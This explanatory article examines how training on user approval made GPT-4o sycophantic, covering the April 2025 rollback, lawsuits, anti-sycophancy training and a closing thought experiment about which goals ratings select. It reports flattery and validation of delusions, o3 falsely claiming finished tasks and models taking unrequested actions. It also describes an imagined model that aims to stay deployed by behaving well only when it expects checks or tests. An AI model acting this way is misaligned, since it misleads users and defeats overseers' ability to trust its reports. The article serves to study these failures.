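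The friendly rewrites did not distort anyone's view of the dispute, which suggests that warmth alone is mostly a matter of taste. But training a model to be warm may also make it more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training for warmth reduced accuracy and increased sycophancy. In their own experiment, they trained a small Llama model against AI judges that rewarded values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a version whose judges played those values down. The effect was small, and they had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

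Removing a harmless bias can also strengthen a harmful one. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias redirects the pressure of training to others. Models often write more when they are unsure, because qualifications take up space. A penalty on length could therefore lead a model to drop qualifications such as "this depends on your contract" first, making the answer sound more certain than it should.

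## What happened when OpenAI gave user signals more weight in GPT-4o?

GPT‑4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and remains the best-documented case of a company training a chatbot heavily on its users' preferences. OpenAI described part of what happened in two posts about the update it withdrew in April 2025. Much of the rest is known from newspaper interviews with current and former staff, many of whom spoke anonymously. OpenAI has little reason to invent faults in its own work, but it may have left some out. The anonymous staff could speak more frankly, but readers can't tell how close each was to the decisions.

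### Training on head-to-head choices

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same message and asks which one she prefers. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported for the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had shifted towards training on users' feedback rather than professional evaluations, and that this helped make GPT‑4o sycophantic. People involved in the training told them that ChatGPT showed such pairs millions of times a day and that OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal. Staff called the method *local user preference optimization*, or LUPO.

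One of these people said that OpenAI trained a language model to have the same preferences as users in side-by-side comparisons, and that engineers could then "stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". This sounds like an ordinary reward model followed by reinforcement learning, with ChatGPT's users in place of the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT. Each choice concerns one reply at one moment, which may be what "local" refers to. Picking the more admiring of two replies doesn't show whether a user wants months of admiration.

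Before the release, versions of GPT‑4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning, according to people who worked on the model. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on LM Arena, it did far better than they expected, and GPT‑4o later topped the site with record scores. Daily users also increased, and one person who worked on the model said the rise was "like a 'wow' bump", not just a small, statistically significant one.

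Many people want help with tasks such as drafting an email, which science tests don't measure. GPT‑4o may have won votes by becoming better at these everyday requests, without improving on science tests. It may also have learned the tone, formatting and agreeableness that win votes regardless of the answer's quality. LM Arena's votes and OpenAI's internal "win rate" can't distinguish between these explanations, because both come from the same kind of side-by-side comparison that LUPO used in training.

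The rise in daily users is also hard to interpret. OpenAI tracked GPT‑4o's contribution on internal dashboards and praised it in staff meetings. But GPT‑4o could handle speech and images, and ChatGPT was growing quickly anyway, so some of those users probably came for other reasons. The remark about statistical significance suggests the speaker had an A/B test in mind, but Schechner and colleagues give no figure for the effect.

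Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. But engineers kept relying on them in later updates because GPT‑4o had done so well with users, according to people who worked on it.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI had signs of trouble a month before the update. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them better than anyone ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company learned from these emails about behaviour it hadn't seen before.

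The next update added the thumbs-based reward, along with fresher training data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Offline tests looked good and the candidate known as HH won its A/B test, although some expert testers felt something was off. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".

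Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Mint.

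OpenAI changed the system prompt late Sunday night, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. HH had been public for less than a week.

OpenAI's posts and the New York Times investigation agree on this sequence but differ on three points that matter for deciding who or what was to blame.

| Question | OpenAI's posts | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
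|---|---|---|
| What did the expert testers object to? | Some said the behaviour felt slightly off; others worried about tone and style; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel about sycophancy, according to three employees |
| Why did HH flatter people? | Several changes combined, including the thumbs reward | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
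| How did the restored version behave? | It gave "more balanced" responses | It was also sycophantic |

If the three employees are right, managers overruled a specific and accurate warning, which is a more serious failure than overruling the vague unease that OpenAI describes among its testers. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because the Slack discussion could have taken place outside the formal testing. OpenAI also acknowledges that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o "for a while". The objection deserved particular attention because the team that made it had spent years making ChatGPT warmer and was unlikely to object to friendliness as such.

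### The signal and its weight

The thumbs data was flawed regardless of how much weight it got. OpenAI says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which fits the evidence from LM Arena votes and from experiments with agreeable chatbots. In its first post, published the week of the rollback, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user who likes a compliment at first may get annoyed when the compliments keep coming.

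Other rewards can offset a flawed signal, but according to OpenAI, the April changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company doesn't say what that signal measured. The signal could have weakened without anyone reducing its weight, because adding another reward to a weighted sum reduces the relative influence of the existing ones.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can reply candidly or flatter the user. The primary reward favours the candid reply by 0.20 and the older preference data favours the flattering one by 0.10, so the candid reply leads by 0.10. Suppose the thumbs reward then shifts the total by 0.06 towards flattery, and memory and fresher data each add the equivalent of another 0.03. The last column uses the earlier calculation for an ideal trained model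 choosing between two answers, with a penalty strength of 0.1.

| Changes in the update | Candid reply's lead | How often the model flatters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 27% |
| Memory only | 0.07 | 33% |
| Fresher data only | 0.07 | 33% |
| Thumbs reward only | 0.04 | 40% |
| All three | −0.02 | 55% |

Each change leaves the candid reply ahead when engineers test it alone, but together they make flattery the more common response. OpenAI similarly reports that its changes looked beneficial individually but may have made the model more flattering when combined. In this example, removing the thumbs reward from the full update would reverse only about half of the increase in flattery, lowering it from 55% to 40%, compared with 27% originally.

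OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. It also reports that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could have measured each change's contribution by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and counting the flattering replies from each version, but neither post reports such a comparison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite and call the overweighting of liked exchanges the "culprit", but they give no measurements either. The thumbs reward probably contributed a good deal, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

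### The missing test and the decision to release

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model and the model's tendency to mirror them, but this work wasn't yet part of the release process. It is hard to argue that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen the need for a sycophancy test, because its own Model Spec discouraged the behavior and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

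Such a test could have been small. By the statistical standard used earlier, about 45 replies from each model are enough to tell one that flatters 27% of the time from one that flatters 55% of the time. This assumes that someone can reliably recognise flattery, and the true change may have been smaller than in the invented example, which would require more replies. But even a test of a few hundred replies would cost far less than an A/B test on live users, and it would measure flattery itself instead of whether people liked it.

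Earlier mistakes had made HH a bad candidate, but even without the test, OpenAI could have discarded it before it did any harm. Instead, it released HH to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between good metrics and the "subjective flags" of expert testers, and says that following the metrics was "the wrong call".

The A/B test may have correctly measured what users liked. The people in it preferred HH's responses, and the average user might have continued to. The people who complained on X and Reddit were OpenAI's most vocal users, and some were deliberately baiting the model into ridiculous answers, so, like the people who click thumbs-up, they weren't a random sample. OpenAI says it watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and decided that HH wasn't meeting expectations, but it doesn't say in its posts whether ratings or return visits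 had fallen. If they hadn't, OpenAI withdrew the update because it judged flattery to be bad for users, even though many of them liked it.

### What the thumbs reward can't explain

The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too, and Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further.

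OpenAI says the April update introduced the thumbs-based reward, so GG was presumably trained without it. If so, that reward can't be the original source of GPT‑4o's flattery. LUPO is a plausible source because it had shaped GPT‑4o for much longer, but supervised fine-tuning or staff decisions to make the model warmer could also have contributed. Earlier models may also have been trained on some thumbs data, since OpenAI says in its first post, without giving dates, that it uses thumbs ratings to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec.

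HH was available for a few days. GG then became the default again, and ChatGPT went on flattering some users through the spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalised and three of whom died. Most of these people can't have been affected only by HH, and the emails that worried Altman arrived before HH existed.

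### Users ask for GPT‑4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with GPT‑5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable" and less likely to use unnecessary emoji. Scores of users objected to the colder tone, and Altman soon restored GPT‑4o for paying subscribers. One person told him on Reddit that people's strong bonds with the old model should count "as a measure of success".

That argument is stronger than it may look. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT‑4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. For someone like him, attachment to the model may reflect a real benefit. But a person whose delusion the model had encouraged would show much the same attachment, so OpenAI couldn't judge whether GPT‑4o was good for people by how strongly users protested. At a public question session in October,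 Altman said that GPT‑4o was a model "that some users really love" and that it had harmed others.

The protesters were also a small and unusual group. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* (2026), a Syracuse University researcher who analysed posts from the #Keep4o campaign found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of them. Users who were content with GPT‑5 had little reason to post, but OpenAI still gave in to the campaign.

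The episode suggests that an agreeable model becomes harder to remove the longer people use it. OpenAI reversed the April update within days, while users were mocking it. GPT‑4o had been ChatGPT's default for about 15 months when OpenAI removed it, long enough for people to build habits and relationships around it.

### Altman's December memo

In late 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff (Goldman, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, 2025). He wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues quote his instruction to improve it through "better use of user signals".

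According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman said in the memo that using these signals to improve the model was the company's number one priority. As an example, he said the model "should be at the top of things like LM arena", a leaderboard. He also wanted ChatGPT to make more use of personalisation, in which the model draws on facts about the user and summaries of past conversations. Some doctors and victims' advocates suspect that this feature worsened some users' mental health problems.

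Schechner and colleagues interpret the instruction as a call to train more heavily on clicks. LUPO's history makes this likely, but the quoted words could also mean filtering out careless votes, weighing user signals against expert judgements, or using the signals only to choose between finished models. The reference to LM Arena is more concerning, because its voters tend to reward undeserved agreement.

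OpenAI said publicly that it had learned from April. It told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and a spokeswoman said that expert review, safety systems and extensive testing let it make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". Altman reportedly believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now capture the benefits. Newer models have done better on safety tests, according to Digital Trends (2026), so the memo did not simply bring back the behaviour of April 2025, but those results don't show how much weight user signals now carry.

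The memo is stronger evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed. Less than eight months after withdrawing an update that had overweighted user feedback, they still regarded such feedback as one of the best ways to compete. The company had declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in the spring and another in October to speed up ChatGPT's growth, so some staff had to limit the influence of user approval on the model while the company urgently wanted more of that approval.

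### The end of GPT‑4o

OpenAI announced in late January 2026 that it would retire GPT‑4o, and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. It cited declining use, saying only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chatted with the model each day. That figure understates demand, because GPT‑4o was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month, who had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including several against the retirement.

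Mint reports that people briefed on the decision gave the Journal another reason. Officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. If this is accurate, OpenAI withdrew GPT‑4o partly because of harms that the company's measures of popularity had not captured. The model's popularity had still kept it available for six months after OpenAI first tried to replace it.

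### What the lawsuits allege

Families and former users have sued OpenAI over GPT‑4o, though no court has yet confirmed their claims in the cases described here. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, accused ChatGPT of acting as his "suicide coach". According to PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*, OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility, saying he had shown risk factors long before using ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use.

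Seven more suits followed in November. According to Fortune (2025), they claimed that OpenAI knowingly released GPT‑4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The complaints also allege that Altman moved the launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before Google planned to unveil a Gemini model, and that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) repeats these claims in its report on a Canadian mother's suit over her daughter's death. The claims about a rushed launch concern events almost a year before the thumbs reward, so even a ruling for the families on this point would not show that thumbs data caused the harm.

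Counts of the suits differ. In June 2026, IBTimes UK reported at least 18 related cases in a coordinated California proceeding, plus a suit by the state of Florida. In October, Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal article, reported at least 13 alleging harm from GPT‑4o. The lower figure may be older or count only cases about that model. The Journal also linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to extended ChatGPT conversations in 2025, though some of these cases involved other AI models. Digital Trends cautions that such links don't establish that chatbot use caused each incident.

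Another suit came in late October 2026 from the parents of Bowen Wan, a programmer with severe epilepsy who died that February. They allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her anti-seizure medicine and hide this from her doctors. The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства* (2026) reports the case, citing the New York Times, which saw the conversations. Wan was using GPT‑4o, which OpenAI removed the day after she is presumed to have died. An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and stressed that it involved an earlier version of ChatGPT.

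Transcripts can show that a model encouraged someone, but not which part of its training caused this. OpenAI's internal records could help identify the cause if the courts make them public. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by early 2026, most of them involving GPT‑4o. This is weak evidence that GPT‑4o was more dangerous than its rivals. ChatGPT accounts for about 71% of generative AI traffic, according to PolitiFact, and GPT‑4o was its default model for over a year, so GPT‑4o would probably account for most cases anyway.

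Direct comparisons between models avoid that problem. In April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London concluded that GPT‑4o tended to support users' delusional ideas, while Claude and the newer GPT‑5.2 interrupted such conversations and advised people to seek help. Grok and Gemini, which other companies trained, showed the same tendency as GPT‑4o. The comparison is therefore evidence of a problem with GPT‑4o, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's use of user signals caused it.

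## What holds user approval in check during training?

OpenAI partly blamed its model's flattery in April 2025 on the weakening of a reward signal that had been holding it in check. The harm a flawed user signal can do depends largely on how strong such checks are. A developer can have an AI grader score answers against written principles, ask specialists to judge them, reward results that a program can verify, or test the finished model and withhold it if it does badly.

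### Written principles and their weight

OpenAI sets out its principles in its Model Spec, and Anthropic sets out its own in a constitution that describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) explains how the company turned the constitution into a training signal for relationship advice. Anthropic's researchers looked for the kinds of pushback that tend to make Claude give in, such as criticism of its first assessment or a flood of one-sided detail. They built artificial conversations around these patterns and had Claude write two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the responses followed the constitution. Users take no part in this step, so their approval doesn't affect the grades, although an AI grader can also favour agreement, as the experiment with Google's Gemma showed.

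Scoring replies against a set of principles restrains user approval only if that score carries enough weight. In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that her partner came home late twice this week and asks whether he is losing interest. Reply A says he is clearly pulling away. Reply B says two evenings are too little to go on and asks what he told her. A scores 0.9 for user approval and B scores 0.6, while a grader applying the principles gives A 0.5 and B 0.7. If the two scores are added with equal weight, A wins by 1.4 to 1.3, so B wins only if the principles score has more than 1.5 times the weight of approval.

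| Weight on approval | Weight on principles | Reply A's reward | Reply B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.7, but a lenient grader gives A 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The two replies tie when the principles carry 60% of the weight, and B wins above that. With the lenient grader, they would tie at about 86%. A reward's influence also depends on how far apart it scores the answers, so two developers could use the same weights and train quite different models.

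### Specialists, checkable results and release tests

Specialists can judge some answers that users can't. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this work reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, physicians and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found 39–52% fewer bad responses than with GPT‑4o. The two ranges may come from different comparisons, and Platformer notes that the experts don't always agree.

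Expert time is also scarce. ChatGPT reportedly asked users millions of times a day to choose between two answers, so 1,800 expert verdicts are probably more useful as a test or as a standard for an automatic grader than as a separate reward.

In mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, so a wrong answer fails no matter how well it is worded. Most of Composer's training used simulated tasks with rewards for correct code. But a model can learn to exploit an imperfect check. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it hadn't.

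In training GPT‑5's reasoning model, OpenAI gave it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. The rate of deceptive responses fell from 47% with o3 to 17% with GPT‑5 in coding tasks, and from 61% to 11% when web-browsing tools were broken. Users would probably prefer a claim of success to an admission of failure, at least until they checked, so rewarding the admission counteracts the pressure to win approval as well as the incentive to cheat.

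At OpenAI, a bad test result before release doesn't automatically stop a launch, because staff decide how much deterioration to accept. GPT‑5's fast chat model did significantly worse than GPT‑4o on OpenAI's tests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI released it anyway and promised improvements. It noted that its o4‑mini model scored about the same on threatening hate speech, and its researchers judged the sexual content to be low in severity.

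### Training against flattery

OpenAI also scored GPT‑5's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT‑4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT‑5's chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the chat model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT‑4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

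OpenAI gave no starting rate for the live test. If, for example, 10% of GPT‑4o's replies had been sycophantic, about 3% of GPT‑5's would be. The live figures are better evidence than the results from the fixed prompts because they come from what people actually ask. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the same kind of grader produced both the reward and the test scores. If so, GPT‑5 may have learned to avoid only the flattery that this grader recognises.

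Anthropic started by measuring how often Claude flattered people. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, it extracted about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they made up 12% of the 38,000 conversations and so accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

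Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back more often about relationships (21%, against an average of 15% elsewhere), and Anthropic thinks this partly explains why Claude was more sycophantic in those conversations. But if pushback has the same effect in every domain, six more percentage points of it would add only about half a point of sycophancy, so it can't explain much. Anthropic also mentions that Claude hears only one side of a quarrel, which probably matters more.

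To test Claude Opus 4.7 after the new training, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had flattered someone and had Opus 4.7 continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. Users had shared these conversations by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so Anthropic was using the clicks as a source of test cases rather than as a reward. Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships was half that of Opus 4.6, and it improved in other domains as well. Anthropic makes no claim about how much the new training data contributed to the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models.

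*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy on Anthropic's automated audit, which runs from 1 to 10, and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. These later company figures are harder to interpret because both are so close to the minimum that the audit can show little further progress, and neither has a margin of error.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to isolating the effect of a reward. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with artificial conversations. Each conversation tested one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about risk, and the model was rewarded according to written criteria for that trait. They gave a second model the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

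The model with the 5% did better on 44 of 53 tests that hadn't been part of its training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Sycophancy was among the measures that improved. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained another model on the same artificial conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model made no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, while the trait reward had produced significant gains on seven of them.

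The improvement therefore came from what the researchers rewarded, and a small share of training was enough to produce it. Developers have another way to shift the balance, then: they can apply a different reward to selected conversations and leave the formula for most answers alone. But the other 95% of the training data stayed the same, so the experiment didn't test whether the trait reward would still outweigh user approval if that portion relied on approval more heavily.

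### What outside researchers found

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, supports the claim that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic are safer. It also shows that short tests can be misleading. The researchers gave five models the same history of up to 116 turns, in which a fictional user called Lee becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. Human raters scored what each model wrote next. As the history got longer, GPT‑4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse, while GPT‑5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 intervened more strongly.

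The GPT‑4o tested was the original version from May 2024, so its poor results can't be due to the thumbs reward that OpenAI added in 2025. A researcher playing Lee produced the conversation history with GPT‑5 in the ordinary ChatGPT interface in September 2025, a month after OpenAI reported the 69% and 75% falls in sycophancy. GPT‑5 took a name, claimed to be becoming conscious and helped Lee collect evidence for his delusion. The researcher was deliberately steering it, so the conversation can't show how often this happens, but it does show that such conversations were still possible after a large drop in average sycophancy.

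*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Each model wrote the next reply for 589 conversation histories. Every model produced fewer sycophantic and delusional replies than the original transcripts contained, but newer and larger models weren't consistently better. GPT‑5.4 wrote more delusional replies when it was given more of the conversation.

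GPT‑4o also did much better when the researchers ran it again, although it had written most of the original replies. This is partly because they had selected conversations that went badly, and a model won't repeat every bad reply on a second attempt. Anthropic's test of Opus 4.7 selected its cases in a similar way, so a low rate there is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems unless the older model is also run again.

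Tests like that of Nicholls and colleagues also use the API, where models can behave differently than in the consumer product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each and found large differences. In the chat interface, which most people use, ChatGPT‑5 showed less sycophancy and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT‑4o. Digital Trends reports that the nonprofit lab Transluce found a more recent model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. OpenAI reports that its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86%.

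The evidence on everyday flattery is less encouraging. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions, on average, 50% more than people did. The Decoder reports that GPT‑5 was one of them, but the average doesn't show how it did. A table on Wizwand, a site that compiles benchmark results, lists sycophancy rates of 53 for GPT‑5.2, 34 for GPT‑4o and 2 for Claude Opus 4.6. The two OpenAI models ranked in the opposite order in the delusion study. Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, and a model that challenges a delusion may still drop a correct answer when a user insists.

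### How much do user signals weigh?

No major developer is known to have published how much weight it gave user signals in training a released model. Meta came closest with its account of its experiment with hearts. The table combines company statements with journalists' reports.

| Developer | What is known about user signals in training |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thumbs data served as a reward in April 2025; staff described training on side-by-side choices; a sycophancy score was a reward for GPT‑5 |
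| Anthropic | Conversations that users rate supply test cases; an AI grader applies the constitution |
| Meta | Published the weights and results of its hearts experiment, but not the weights in its products |
| xAI | AI judges supplied the style and personality rewards for Grok 4.1; live votes compared versions |
| Google | LMArena says Google draws on its evaluations; no public account of user ratings as a reward for Gemini |
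| Cursor | Programmers' behaviour supplies a reward for Composer; the formula is secret |

System cards, the documents companies publish about a new model's training and safety, don't disclose how much weight user approval gets. OpenAI's card for GPT‑5 lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its data. That phrase could cover a thumbs-up, a contractor's ranking or an engineer's model answer. OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT‑5.6 describes the training data in similarly general terms. Even if a company published the exact weight, outsiders would learn little without the scores it multiplies. A company could reveal more by training otherwise identical models with and without the user signal and publishing the difference, as Meta did.

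The balance between user approval and other training signals probably varies by product. A chatbot answers many questions that no program can check, so user approval is one of the easiest kinds of evidence to get. A coding agent can learn mostly from tests, with users' reactions added at the end. This limits flattery but can leave other faults uncorrected. OpenAI reports that in coding tasks GPT‑5.6 rarely goes beyond what the user intended, for example by taking actions nobody asked for, but does so more often than GPT‑5.5. A reward based only on whether the task is finished does not discourage extra actions.

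Business customers contribute fewer ratings because OpenAI doesn't train on their conversations unless they opt in. OpenAI can ask some of them for feedback directly, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. These partners know whether a model helps with their own work, but the card doesn't describe what OpenAI changed in response to their feedback. Companies that build on the API may also get models influenced by consumers' tastes, since OpenAI offered GPT‑5's reasoning model in both the API and ChatGPT.

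### A minor ingredient or a recurring pressure?

One reading of this evidence is that user approval now plays a minor role in training and that staff supervise it closely. OpenAI and Anthropic both measure sycophancy and train against it, and in outside tests their newer models have generally reinforced delusions less than GPT‑4o did. OpenAI also keeps adding tests. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) describes an internal document that estimates that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about conflicts with other people. According to the document, ChatGPT can make these conflicts worse by stirring up users' emotions and by giving firm answers to questions nobody could answer, such as whether a partner's love will return. OpenAI says it has worked with mental health experts on a test of how new versions handle difficult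 relationship questions.

The other reading is that competition keeps increasing the weight given to approval. The same internal document shows that the problem continued after the April 2025 rollback, and in a memo that December, Altman again made better use of user signals a priority. The Insider, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a similar course for OpenAI's planned "adult mode" in ChatGPT. In August 2025, Altman cited not putting a "sexbot" in ChatGPT as a decision that was better for the world but not for winning the competition. Two months later, he announced plans for erotic text conversations.

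OpenAI's own advisory council on well-being unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, and some staff feared that the company was deliberately making users dependent in order to earn money. OpenAI then postponed the launch indefinitely. Internal objections contributed to the delay, as did an age-checking system that at one stage mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Objections can therefore still delay a popular feature, but OpenAI said it still believed in the idea. Its official reason for the delay was that other work came first, including the chatbot's personality and personalisation.

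There is fairly good evidence that newer OpenAI and Anthropic models encourage delusions less, but nothing published shows that user approval carries less weight in their training. If a company doubled the weight on approval and strengthened its penalty for sycophancy at the same time, measured flattery could fall while approval gained influence over everything the penalty doesn't cover. Platformer quoted a ChatGPT reply about emotional dependence that ended by asking the user what made conversations with it feel "easier or better than talking to people", and Platformer's writer saw the question as an attempt to keep the user talking. A therapist might ask much the same question, so a single reply proves little, but the reply would probably pass a test that checks only for praise and agreement.

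## Can ratings of answers select a model's goals?

Ratings can shape a model's goal only where different goals lead to different ratings. For example, a chatbot might ask a lonely user why she finds talking to it easier than talking to people. It could be asking because it aims to help her or because it aims to keep her typing, and her rating would be the same in both cases.

### From a rated answer to a goal

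The argument has four steps:

1. In reinforcement learning, a high score makes an answer more likely by strengthening whatever computation in the model produced it.
2. The score depends on the answer. If two goals lead to the same answer, they earn the same credit.
3. Ratings can therefore favour one goal over another only on prompts where the two goals lead to different answers.
4. Even on those prompts, the user has to be able to see the difference and care about it enough to react differently.

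A simple formula for comparing goals A and B follows:

A's average advantage = share of prompts where the answers differ × share of users who can see the difference × how much higher those users rate A's answer

Suppose an honest model and a flattering one answer differently on 2% of prompts, half the users can see the difference, and those users rate the honest answer 0.1 higher. With these invented numbers, the honest model's average rating is 0.001 higher. That advantage is zero if nobody can see the difference, and negative if users prefer the flattery.

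When two goals would earn equal ratings, which one a model adopts depends mostly on what it was like before it was trained on the ratings. If its developers had already made it candid by fine-tuning it on candid examples, and raters can't tell whether an answer is candid, training on their ratings won't push the model to become more or less candid.

### Three imagined models

Three equally capable models could have different goals. One aims at the user's welfare and another at the user's approval. The third aims to stay deployed, so it gives whatever answers will make its developer keep it in service.

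| Situation | Welfare model | Approval model | Deployment model | Signals that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks how far away the Moon is | Correct answer | Correct answer | Correct answer | None |
| A user wants to open a ski shop in a town without snow | Points out the lack of snow | Praises the plan | Whichever answer the developer's process rewards | Ratings may favour praise; a specialist or a grader using written principles favours candour |
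| The model got a pension estimate wrong and the user hasn't noticed | Admits the error | Keeps quiet | Admits it only if the developer is likely to check | A program or specialist that checks the sum |
| A user wants help to stop using the product | Helps her leave | Helps her leave | Suggests a cheaper plan, if return visits count | Ratings favour helping; retention favours the cheaper plan |

All three models get the same ratings for the Moon question, however many people ask it. This is also true of much of a chatbot's ordinary work, so a large share of its ratings may provide no information about its goal.

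The owner of the ski shop can tell praise from criticism and may well prefer praise. If she does, her thumbs-up trains the model away from serving her welfare. If the developer adds a grader that rewards candour and gives it enough weight, training selects against the approval model. But the deployment model then points out the lack of snow too, so its answer no longer differs from the welfare model's.

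The pension error is harder for users to correct through ratings. A model that admits it draws attention to a mistake the user would otherwise have missed, and may get a thumbs-down as a result. A program that redoes the calculation would catch the error immediately, but the user might not notice it until she retires.

The request to stop is unusual because two user signals disagree. The user will probably like a model that helps her cancel, but the company will record her as someone who didn't come back. If the company chooses between candidate models by how many users return each day, it favours the one that talks people out of leaving. Her approval can't offset that unless she rates the answer before she leaves. Neither signal separates the welfare model from the approval model here.

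The deployment model is the hardest to detect because its answers depend on what the developer is measuring. The developer would catch it only when the model misjudged what someone would check or failed to recognise a test.

### Does training produce a model that wants reward?

The *behavioural selection model* is a way of predicting which goals training will favour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, explains it in terms of *cognitive patterns*, the parts of a language model's processing that drive its behaviour. The method is to identify patterns that would make the language model behave during training in ways that cause training to keep those patterns, so that they still influence it after release. The post describes three candidates.

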